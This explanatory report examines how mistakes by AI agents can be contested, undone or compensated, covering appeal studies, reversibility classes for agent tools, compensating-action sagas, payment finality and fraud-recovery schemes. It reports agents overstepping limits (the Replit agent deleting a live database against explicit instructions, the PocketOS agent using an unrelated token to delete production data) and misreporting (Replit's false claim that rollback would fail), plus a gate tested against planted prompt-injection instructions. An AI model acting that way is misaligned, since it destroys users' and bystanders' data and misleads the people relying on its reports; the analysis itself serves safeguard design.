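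A person can sign off on an automated decision after almost no review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 payment requests that its software had marked for refusal. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, a patient who appeals such a refusal is in practice asking for the first human review.

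European law tries to keep human review from being a formality. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, a lender cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee routinely follow a score. The UK Act treats a decision as automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement in it. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. But a complaint handler who spends a second on each case would satisfy the wording of such a rule without giving the user much of a review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for.

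### Do better appeal procedures help?

Most experiments on appeals have tested whether people think a procedure is fair. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several ways of appealing automated content moderation decisions with having no appeal. None made participants see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the use of automation and the platform's inconsistency, which a better appeal form would not fix.

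Other experiments have been more encouraging. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) asked 267 people about automated loan decisions. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when the applicant could contest the decision, but there was no evidence that human oversight had the same effect. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons et al., 2022) asked people to choose between review procedures. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result.

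Participants in the last experiment also tended to consider a procedure fairer if it seemed more likely to give them the result they wanted. Perceived fairness is therefore poor evidence of accuracy. A company could probably make its complaints procedure more popular by having a friendly employee listen to each customer, even if it rejected the same complaints as before.

There is much less experimental evidence on accuracy, and the best of it concerns human judges. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions for an extra check, in which staff lawyers could point out legal errors before the judge issued the decision. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied almost 600,000 cases and found that the check had no appreciable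 effect on how often veterans appealed or a court reversed the board.

They concluded that the program's design made this likely. The board also used the checks to measure its own accuracy, so finding more errors would have lowered its score. An agent's provider would face the same temptation if it judged complaints about its own agent and advertised how rarely it had to correct anything.

### What carries over to agents

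The 80 percent success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals is a poor guide to a user's chances of reversing an agent's action. Those patients were asking an insurer to reverse its own decision. When a user disputes an agent's booking, the hotel may have done nothing wrong and will usually resist paying for someone else's mistake. Success rates also vary too much between health insurance programs to predict anything about agents.

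The low rate of appeal is more likely to carry over to AI agents. Many people won't notice that an agent paid $12 too much for a shirt, and most of those who do won't think it's worth the time to complain. This weakens a rule that makes providers pay for their agents' mistakes. If only 10 percent of the people an agent harms ask for a refund, the provider bears about a tenth of the cost and has less reason to fix the software.

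Providers could look for the remaining errors themselves. A provider that keeps both the user's message and the final order can have people outside the complaints team compare them for a random sample of purchases each month. This would give an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on who complained. It would miss some mistakes, such as booking a hotel that met every written condition but turned out to be noisy, and it would do little for bystanders.

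Robodebt also shows why one successful complaint should lead to a search for other people affected by the same error. If an agent books a hotel in Naples, Florida, for someone flying to Italy, it may have done the same to hundreds of other users of the same software. The provider can search its records for them while there is still time to cancel. If it only refunds the traveller who complained, it repeats the department's mistake of treating each tribunal ruling as a problem with a single debt. Regulators could require providers to report errors that affect many users, including those discovered through a single complaint.

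The rule against collecting disputed money is harder to apply to agents. A government department can wait for a debt until the appeal is over, and it can afford to lose the money if waiting was a mistake. But taking back the $600 for an agent's booking while the user disputes it could leave a small hotel without money it has earned.

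## Which agent actions can be technically undone?

A successful complaint does little good if nobody can reverse what the agent did. If an agent has damaged a file, the user can replace it with a saved copy, which is exact restoration. If the agent bought an unwanted shirt, the shop can refund the price minus postage, which is a compensating action that offsets the purchase without restoring the exact earlier state. Sometimes neither is possible, for example when an agent has deleted the only copy of a photograph.

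### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Someone saved the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the agent acted.
2. Whoever wants to undo the action already has permission to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen the change, received it or acted on it.

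The $600 hotel booking meets only the first condition. The hotel's records show that the room had been available, but only the hotel can put it back on sale. The hotel has also acted on the booking by turning the other traveller away.

The second condition depends on who is trying to undo the action. At the Australian gym, the booking assistant could not give the stranger his place back, but the gym could. An agent that reports an action as irreversible may only lack permission to reverse it.

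### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database | Act freely |
| R1: restorable | All three conditions hold | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
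| R2: compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again, though a small trace may remain | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Sending a confidential document to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorization |

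A message to an outsider stays in R4 even if the sender can delete it afterwards, because the recipient may have read it.

Under this scheme, a hotel room with free cancellation would be R2, but the user's non-refundable room would be R3 at best, because she needs the hotel's agreement to get her money back. The label for "book a room" therefore has to depend on the cancellation terms. Waghmare and Sufi wrote software that can apply different classes to the same tool depending on the details of the request, and that treats any tool it does not recognize as R4.

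The classes do not measure how much harm an action does. If an agent cancels a passenger's flight, the passenger may be able to buy another ticket at a known price but could still miss a funeral.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are in R4, the least recoverable class, and only about a quarter allow restoration or compensation at a limited cost.

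The protocol already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these annotations into their own classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and the annotations disagreed with the new labels on 118. The annotations were more cautious in 85 cases and less cautious in 33. They can't mark an action as compensable, so they disagreed with the new labels on all 13 compensable (R2) tools in the comparison. For 20 tools, an agent that followed the annotations would have acted without approval where the new labels required it.

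They also tested a gate, software that holds an action until someone approves it, on 2,158 recorded runs from two public test sets. In 949 of these runs, an attacker had planted instructions for the agent. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those they could link the result to a particular action. The gate would have held all 29 actions. A simple rule that asks for approval before the agent changes anything, but not before it reads, would have held 18. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run for each.

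The gate made 11 additional catches with nine extra requests, but all 11 came from one feature. Once an agent has read data, the gate treats opening a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can carry information to the site's owner. When Waghmare and Sufi counted page visits as ordinary reading, the gate also held only 18 of the 29. The result is good evidence for watching what agents send out through their browsers, but much weaker evidence on whether the labels for bookings, files and databases are correct. The runs came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody knows what the agents or their users would have done after a real pause.

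The two researchers drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them and rated 148, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Of those ratings, 75 (50.7 percent) matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. Because this was one coauthor's AI-assisted review, it cannot show how far independent experts would agree.

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and these were the hardest to rate. Weighted by each class's share of the 536 tools, agreement would be about 74 percent, mainly because read-only tools are easy to recognize. But the review moved 30 of the 31 tools with the draft label R1 to a higher class, so exact restoration may be rarer than the draft labels suggest.

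Experiments showed why a single label for an action can be wrong. The researchers typed text into a web form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. The unsaved text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor that supports formatting was lost in all three. Whether closing a tab destroys a user's work depends on the browser and the page, which an agent may not check first.

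### When undoing erases someone else's work

Restoring an earlier state, even from a perfect copy, can erase legitimate changes made since. Suppose an agent wrongly rewrites the first paragraph of a shared report on Monday, and a colleague corrects the budget in the fourth paragraph on Tuesday. On Wednesday the user notices the agent's mistake and restores a snapshot of the whole file saved on Sunday. This reverses the agent's rewrite but also erases the colleague's correction, so the colleague, who never used the agent, now has a complaint against the user.

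Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with small test files. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the later work in all eight tests that included a later edit. They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current version, and undoes only the agent's changes. The merge preserved the later work in all four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. Where both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

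The same thing happened in a database when an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table removed the row too. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared "before" with "after" would have passed despite the lost row. Undoing an action should instead produce the state that would exist if the agent had not made its mistake. No snapshot contains that state once other people have carried on working.

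A simple precaution is to save the current state before restoring an older one, so that the colleague can at least get the correction back. Another is to restore the old copy in a separate place. Railway, a database hosting company, describes a recovery feature that creates a new database next to the live one, set to a moment the customer chooses. The customer can then copy across only the missing records. The archive goes back seven days, so the feature can't reverse a mistake that nobody notices for two weeks.

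Outside computing, there may be no second copy to work in. If the gym's class fills up before the stranger complains, the gym can restore his place only by removing someone who accepted a place in good faith. A compensating action would be better, such as adding a place or offering him the next class.

### Chains of compensating actions

Agents often take several steps before anyone objects. Database engineers faced a similar problem with long transactions, and in 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a solution they called a saga. It divides a transaction into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, … and gives each step a compensating step *C*₁, *C*₂, …. If the transaction fails after step *j*, the system works backwards:

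*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

It reverses the last step first because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea of compensating actions to AI agents. Their examples are sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. They argue that the available actions limit how well an agent can adapt when its user changes her mind. Even a more capable model cannot unsend an email or reverse a settled payment.

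Suppose the user with the $600 room had asked her agent only to look into a trip, and it took four steps.

| What the agent did | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Booked the non-refundable room for $600 | Cancel and ask the hotel for a refund | Up to $600 lost |
| 2. Bought an $80 train ticket | Cancel it for a $15 fee | $15 lost |
| 3. Added the trip to her private calendar | Delete the entry | Nothing |
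| 4. Emailed a client to say when she would arrive | Send a correction | The client may already have moved a meeting |

A saga would begin with the email and end with the hotel. If the hotel then refuses the refund, the user will have lost $615 and already told her client that she isn't coming. If she had known the $600 was gone, she might have preferred to make the trip. She should ask the hotel first and wait for its answer before taking the other steps. Sagas work in databases because the designers can make sure that each compensating step eventually succeeds, but a hotel can refuse a refund.

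A user who wants to keep a trip but change the hotel doesn't need to undo everything. Zhai and colleagues propose going back only as far as the earliest step that conflicts with her new wishes. In tests with simulated tools, on tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel, the results were about as good as those from starting again, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tests did not measure how real merchants respond.

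Under their rule, the agent keeps its actions from before the conflicting step and reverses the later ones. In the example, the agent booked the hotel first, so it would cancel the train ticket too. If it had bought the train ticket first, the user could have kept it. An agent that leaves its non-refundable purchases until last therefore lets its user save more.

### Replit: a recovery the agent ruled out

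In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose software builds applications from plain-language instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Tom's Hardware reports that, by the agent's own count, the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. These were outsiders, but Fortune describes no harm to them.

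When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier checkpoint, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. He told Fortune he should have challenged the agent's account of what it had done. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the product had backups that users could restore with one click, and promised Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV.

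If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records he could have restored. An agent's statement that data is gone deserves no more trust than its explanation of why it acted. A user should check the backups herself or ask the provider.

According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and changes to the database. A person working alone may have to repeat an afternoon's work, while an application with customers could lose their orders. Replit has since begun automatically separating the development database from the live one, which makes both the agent's mistake and the rollback less dangerous.

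### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, two days to recover

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, which ran in the coding tool Cursor on the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

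The volume also held the routine backups. The most recent copy that PocketOS could find was three months old, and the company restored that.

The first people harmed were rental customers who had nothing to do with the agent. On Saturday morning, they arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer firms were missing from PocketOS's restored database because the snapshot was taken before they became customers. The payment company Stripe was still billing them because its records had not been rolled back.

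PocketOS got its data back on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway, which hosted the database, restored it within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive speaking to Crane. Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) that it keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. The deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, although Railway still had them.

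Railway needed only half an hour to undo a deletion that had seemed irreversible to PocketOS. Most of the delay came from finding someone who knew about the other backups and could use them. Crane says he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

Restoring Friday's database also raised the problem of how to combine it with the bookings the rental firms had spent the weekend re-entering. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, but does not explain how anyone combined the two versions. A backup also could not undo the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday morning. They would need compensation for the extra work and any lost business, and their contract was with PocketOS, not with Cursor or Railway.

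Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and a less visible customer might not have had the same help. On Railway's forum, docrocket-mad asked about a database that a mistaken command had emptied, in a post titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply said that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had set up backups. The customer then cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer. This is only a hint of unequal treatment, because the reply may have come from another user and the two cases may differ technically. A hosting company could remove the doubt by publishing which backups it keeps, for how long, and how any customer can ask for them.

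Railway used to give users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion only if they made it through its website, not if a program sent the same command directly. Abdelwahab says that both now get the 48 hours. This change made a practically irreversible action restorable without changing the agent.

### How often are agents' actions irreversible?

The best available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that 0.8 percent of agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests an agent makes to other software) from companies and developers using Anthropic's models. Claude classified each call from its context.

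This is far below the 21 percent of tools that Waghmare and Sufi put in R4, but their figure counts tools, not actions. An agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends, so the tools that do lasting damage account for few of its actions. The two studies also used different definitions and judges.

The 0.8 percent may be too high or too low, because Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to reverse. Long coding tasks also count more heavily than short errands because they involve more calls. The data covers late 2025 and early 2026, before some current shopping services were available. A sample with more purchases would probably contain more actions that are hard to undo. Some payments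 are final, meaning the sender has no right to reverse them.

A small share of actions can still affect a large share of tasks. If each action had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a task of 50 actions would have about a 33 percent chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because irreversible actions tend to cluster in certain tasks, such as sending out a batch of emails, but the risk for a long task can still be well above 0.8 percent.

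The 0.8 percent figure also counts actions that users wanted, presumably including most emails to customers. The irreversible share is likely to be much higher among disputed actions, because a user who can restore a file in two clicks has no reason to complain.

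## Can a final payment be recalled or held back?

If the user's agent had paid for the hotel room by instant bank transfer, the hotel would have received the $600 within seconds, and the user would have had no chargeback or other right to reverse the payment. The hotel could still choose to return the money, or a court could order it to.

### Why some payments are final

For US wire transfers, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a sender cancel an order before the bank accepts it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the sender normally needs that bank's agreement to cancel, and even then can do so only if the payment was unauthorized or resulted from certain mistakes, such as paying twice or sending too much. Instant payment systems, such as FedNow in the US and Pix in Brazil, leave even less time to cancel because the money arrives almost immediately. The sender's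 bank can ask for it back, but the recipient can usually refuse.

A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The sender, or an agent with the sender's secret key, signs a transfer, and a network of computers adds it to a shared ledger called a blockchain. After that, no bank can remove it. Some issuers, including Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze tokens at a particular address, but a user whose agent overpaid has no general right to demand a freeze.

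Recipients like final payments because they can hand over goods, such as a used car, without worrying that the money will be taken back. Satoshi Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that introduced the cryptocurrency, argues that reversible payments make merchants wary of their customers, so they ask for more information than they would otherwise need. Finality also protects people further along a chain of payments. If a hotel uses the $600 to pay its cleaners that afternoon and the payment is reversed the next day, the hotel has to find another $600.

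### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away all of its tokens by mistake. According to ForkLog, its developer, Nick Pash, had given it $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and an account on X, and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token with the same name, and the agent came to hold about 5 percent of the supply.

An X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, saying his uncle needed medical treatment. The agent sent him about 52.4 million tokens. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued them at about $441,788, and Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) at roughly $250,000. Sikder also reported that the agent had sent 1,000 times as many tokens as it intended. Both valuations are paper values, and the recipient sold some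 of the tokens for about $40,000.

The cause is uncertain. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the transfer to a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its existing balance, so that it mistook everything in the wallet for a recent purchase. Whale Alert says observers suspected a decimal or interface error. The agent posted that it had tried to send four dollars. If it sent 1,000 times what it intended, the intended gift was worth several hundred dollars, so the agent's account was probably wrong about that as well.

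Pash had no bank to complain to. He could ask the recipient to return the tokens, or identify him and sue. Courts generally order people to return money they received by mistake, but this recipient could argue that the tokens were a gift, since the agent meant to give him something. The recipient might also have a defence for anything he had already spent in good faith. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) uses the incident to warn that responsibility falls on the user.

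Suing can take years even when everyone knows who has the money. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. Some lenders returned their share, while others kept about $500 million. A federal court let them keep it because Revlon owed them the money, although it was not yet due. An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2022, more than two years after the payment. The Lobstar Wilde recipient has a weaker argument for keeping the money, because nobody owed him anything, but few users could pay for a case like Citibank's.

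### Three ways to get money back after payment

Brazil, the UK and the US have each built a procedure for recovering some final payments. All three procedures are for victims of fraud.

| | Brazil: special return mechanism | UK: scam reimbursement | US: FBI freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspected fraud, or a malfunction at a bank | A fraudster deceived the payer | The victim sent money under fraudulent pretences |
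| Deadline | 80 days after the payment | 13 months after the last payment | The FBI tells victims to act immediately |
| Who pays | The recipient, and others who received the money from him, if any is left | The sending and receiving payment firms, half each | The recipient, if the freeze comes in time |
| Latest share | 9.3% of the disputed amount recovered (2025) | 89% of eligible losses reimbursed (first quarter of 2026) | 58% of the money frozen (2025) |
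| Would an agent's honest mistake qualify? | No | No | No |

The percentages don't show which country recovers stolen money best. British payment firms reimburse victims out of their own funds whether or not anyone catches the thief, Brazilian banks return only the money they find, and the FBI counts frozen money that may not yet have been returned to its owner.

The Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix* sets out how banks handle refunds of Pix payments. When a customer reports fraud, the bank must open a case at once, ideally within 10 minutes and without asking for proof. The recipient's bank immediately blocks the disputed amount, or whatever is left of it, and has seven days to decide whether its customer committed fraud. If it finds fraud, the payer's bank has 72 hours to request the refund, and the recipient's bank generally has six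 hours to send it.

Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (slides, October 2025) explains that banks used to be able to block only the first account to receive the money. Fraudsters quickly spread the money across many other accounts, so most of it was gone by the time the banks acted. The new version of the return mechanism also traces the later payments. In the central bank's example, a victim loses 1,000 reais, and the banks find nothing in the first account but recover 200, 50 and 750 reais from others further down the chain.

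The central bank said that this tracing had been running since 11 May 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0 de valores do Pix* (2026). The 9.3 percent figure therefore comes from the old system. In March the central bank was still working out how to measure the new system's effectiveness, according to the agenda in Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026).

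According to the guide, the mechanism does not refund disappointing purchases or a payer's own mistakes, such as entering the wrong account or ordering a payment twice. Unlike with a card chargeback, failing to recognize a purchase is not enough, and the payer has to show that the seller committed the fraud. A recipient may return a mistaken payment through the banking app within 90 days. No payment rule requires this, but keeping the money can be a crime, according to Tribuna de Minas.

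One part of the Brazilian rules would suit agents better. Pix Automático lets a customer authorize a company to collect regular payments, such as gym fees. If the customer's bank sends a payment that doesn't match what she authorized, the bank must refund her from its own funds, even if she doesn't allege fraud. It can then try to recover the money from the recipient. A similar rule for agents could require the bank to refund any payment above a limit the user had registered with it. The rule would not help a user whose agent stayed within the limit but booked the wrong hotel.

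Scammers also exploit refund procedures. In September, Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir golpes* (2026) reported that the central bank was extending the time to contest a fraudulent refund from 30 to 80 days, to protect merchants from a scam that made them lose their money twice.

The UK's reimbursement rules took effect in October 2024. Over the first 18 months, payment firms returned £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in eligible scams, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Almost a third of the 438,300 claims were not eligible, for example because they were ordinary disputes with a seller. Firms can deduct up to £100 from a refund. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency (Which?, *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*), so it would not have covered the Lobstar Wilde transfer even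 if a fraudster had caused it.

The UK is the only one of the three with a published estimate of the effect on fraud. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that evaluated the scheme for the regulator, estimated in *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* that losses had fallen by £73 million a year, or around 21 percent. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports that the improvement was largest at the firms that had the most fraud before. This is what one would expect if having to pay made firms more careful.

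UK Finance, the banks' trade body, disagrees about the trend and reports that this type of fraud rose by 19 percent in 2025. It counts a case when the bank closes it and includes payments outside the scheme, while Frontier counts a scam by the date of the payment. Frontier's approach is better for judging a rule that started on a particular day, although it can miss recent scams that victims have not yet reported.

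Firms rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care, so the regulator sees no sign that guaranteed refunds made customers reckless, as critics had predicted they would. This is weak evidence, because a firm may not bother to prove carelessness over a small sum. Still, it counts against the worry that users would write sloppy instructions if someone else paid for their agents' mistakes.

An agent that falls for a scam is a harder case than one that makes an honest mistake. Suppose a criminal plants text on a web page that tricks a consumer's agent into sending him £600. The UK scheme covers a consumer who "is deceived into sending a payment", but here the criminal deceived only her agent. A payment firm could refuse her claim on that ground, though this would make little sense, because the criminal meant to deceive whoever was making the payment. Brazil's mechanism covers any fraud by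 the recipient, so a user there should have less trouble.

In the US, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks banks to freeze accounts that have received stolen money. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). It froze 61 percent of the money sent within the US and, by subtraction, about 52 percent of the money sent abroad. In one case, homebuyers wired more than $449,000 to a thief posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers could not reach the receiving bank, but the FBI did, and the bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account.

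The team handles only a small share of cases. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about business email fraud alone that year, more than six times the number of incidents the team took on, so the team's 58 percent is a poor guide to an ordinary victim's chances. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to ask their own bank for a recall as soon as they recognize the fraud. A user whose agent paid too much can also ask for a recall, but she has no crime to report.

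### Holding a payment before it arrives

Stopping a payment is easier than retrieving it. Several countries now delay some transfers, but what triggers the delay varies by country.

Since 30 October 2024, a UK payment firm has been able to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, instead of the first. It must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must also cover any interest or charges the delay causes the customer. This power is useful when a criminal has hijacked an agent, but not when an agent books a real hotel by mistake, because nobody has been dishonest.

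Singapore's rules depend more on the pattern of activity. When someone activates a bank's digital security token on a new device, a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours blocks certain risky actions, such as adding a new payee. This gives the real customer time to notice that a thief has taken over the account. Since October 2025, major banks have also held or rejected transfers that would take more than half the money out of an account within 24 hours, if the account holds at least S$50,000. A rule like this would have caught the Lobstar Wilde transfer, which emptied the agent's holdings, but it would not catch a $600 mistake in a large account.

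China went further in December 2016 by delaying almost every transfer that a person made at a cash machine to someone else's account. The money left after 24 hours, and until then the sender could cancel for any reason, including an honest mistake. In 2019 the central bank let banks drop the delay at machines that displayed the recipient, the amount and a warning that the transfer would be immediate. A warning is less inconvenient than a day's wait, but an agent could click past it.

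India has considered similar delays for payments by phone. In 2023, officials discussed a four-hour delay for the first payment above 2,000 rupees between two people. In 2026, the Reserve Bank of India proposed a one-hour delay for many digital payments above 10,000 rupees, during which the payer could cancel. An hour would be enough for a user who reads an alert on her phone, but probably not for one whose agent shops overnight.

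In Brazil, if a payment looks suspicious, the recipient's bank can block the money for up to 72 hours while it investigates. During that time, the money is in the recipient's account, but he cannot pass it on.

None of these delays seems to have a published estimate of how much it reduced losses or how many legitimate payments it held up. Their effects are hard to work out afterwards because other changes came at the same time. The UK's power to delay payments began in the same month as mandatory reimbursement, so some of the 21 percent fall in losses might come from the delays. China introduced its rule along with new limits on how many full-service accounts a person could open at each bank. A bank could get a clearer answer by delaying a random half of first-time payments and comparing losses, cancellations and complaints between the two halves. Until someone does this, the case for payment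 delays rests mainly on the plausible idea that people will use the time to notice mistakes.

### Escrow and reversible tokens

Stablecoin payments don't pass through a bank that could hold them back, but a program on the blockchain can do a similar job. In 2025 Circle published one called Refund Protocol. The user's agent pays the program instead of the hotel, and the program holds the money in escrow for a set time. An arbiter, whom the parties have to trust to be fair, decides disputes and sets how long each recipient's payments are locked. The program lets the arbiter send disputed money only to the hotel or to a refund address named when the payment was made, so a dishonest arbiter could side with the wrong party but could not keep the money.

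A thief can't move the tokens during the lock because he doesn't have them yet. The hotel can't use the money either, and waiting two weeks for $600 may hurt a small business. Circle's design lets the arbiter release money early, for a fee if the parties agree. If the arbiter orders a refund after the hotel has withdrawn the money, the program can record a debt and collect it from the hotel's future payments. That works for a business that expects more customers, but a thief would stop using the address.

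Escrow would have helped Lobstar Wilde's user only if the agent had sent the gift that way. It also doesn't settle how the arbiter should treat an agent's mistake. An arbiter who applied the card networks' rules would ask whether the hotel had provided what it had agreed to, and the user would lose. The parties would need to agree beforehand that an agent's breach of a clear instruction is grounds for a refund.

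In *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022), Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford proposed tokens for the Ethereum blockchain that remain reversible for a short time after every transfer, for example three days. The recipient gets the tokens immediately and can spend them. A dispute would go as follows:

1. The victim asks for a freeze within the time limit, presents evidence and puts down a deposit, which discourages false claims.
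2. A small group of judges, drawn from a larger pool, quickly decides whether the evidence justifies a freeze.
3. If it does, the program freezes the disputed tokens. If the thief has already passed them on, the program follows the later transfers and freezes tokens in the accounts that received them.
4. Both sides present their case, and the judges either return the tokens to the victim or release them. This may take several weeks.

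Suppose a thief steals 100 tokens and sends 60 to one account and 40 to another. The program can freeze 60 in the first and 40 in the second, so the thief can't avoid a freeze by splitting the tokens. He could still escape by exchanging them for something else before the freeze. The person who accepted them would then bear the risk, even if she didn't know they were stolen. Sellers could protect themselves by refusing reversible tokens until the three days were over, but then the payment would be little faster than a bank transfer. For Pix, Brazil's central bank instead chose to protect sellers who received stolen money in good faith.

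The proposal was designed for theft, and the judges' rules would determine whether it also covered an agent's mistake. Judges who had to rule within hours could recognize a hacked wallet more easily than an order the user says she never wanted.

### The DAO theft

The best-known reversal on a blockchain was possible because of a waiting period that nobody had designed for that purpose. The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum with no managers. Its investors voted on projects, and a program handled the money. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a flaw in the program to withdraw ether, Ethereum's currency, repeatedly before the program updated the attacker's balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

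The flaw was in a feature that let investors leave and start a new fund with their share, so the stolen ether went into a new fund with the same rules. Those rules blocked withdrawals for about four weeks, and withdrawing after that required a proposal and a further wait. The attacker could not spend the ether during this time, although everyone could see it. Volunteers meanwhile used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether to safety.

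Ethereum's developers first planned to have the network ignore any transaction that touched the stolen ether, but dropped the plan when researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. On 20 July most of the network instead adopted a change to the ledger that moved the ether to a program where investors could claim refunds. Without the waiting period, the attacker could have sold the ether within hours, and reversing the theft would then have meant taking it from innocent buyers.

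Opponents argued that the program had done what its code allowed, and that investors had agreed to be bound by that code. They also feared that a ledger changed once for popular victims could be changed again under pressure from governments. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87 percent supported the change, but the voters held only around 5 percent of all ether. Some users rejected the result and continued running the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the money.

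A later case makes the objection about unequal treatment look stronger. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed shared code that hundreds of digital wallets depended on, locking up about 514,000 ether. This was worth more in dollars than the DAO theft, because the price of ether had risen. A proposal to repair the code went to another informal vote in 2018, and 55 percent opposed it. Nobody had stolen the ether, and returning it would have taken nothing from anyone else, but its owners still cannot use it.

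## Should an agent wait before its action takes effect?

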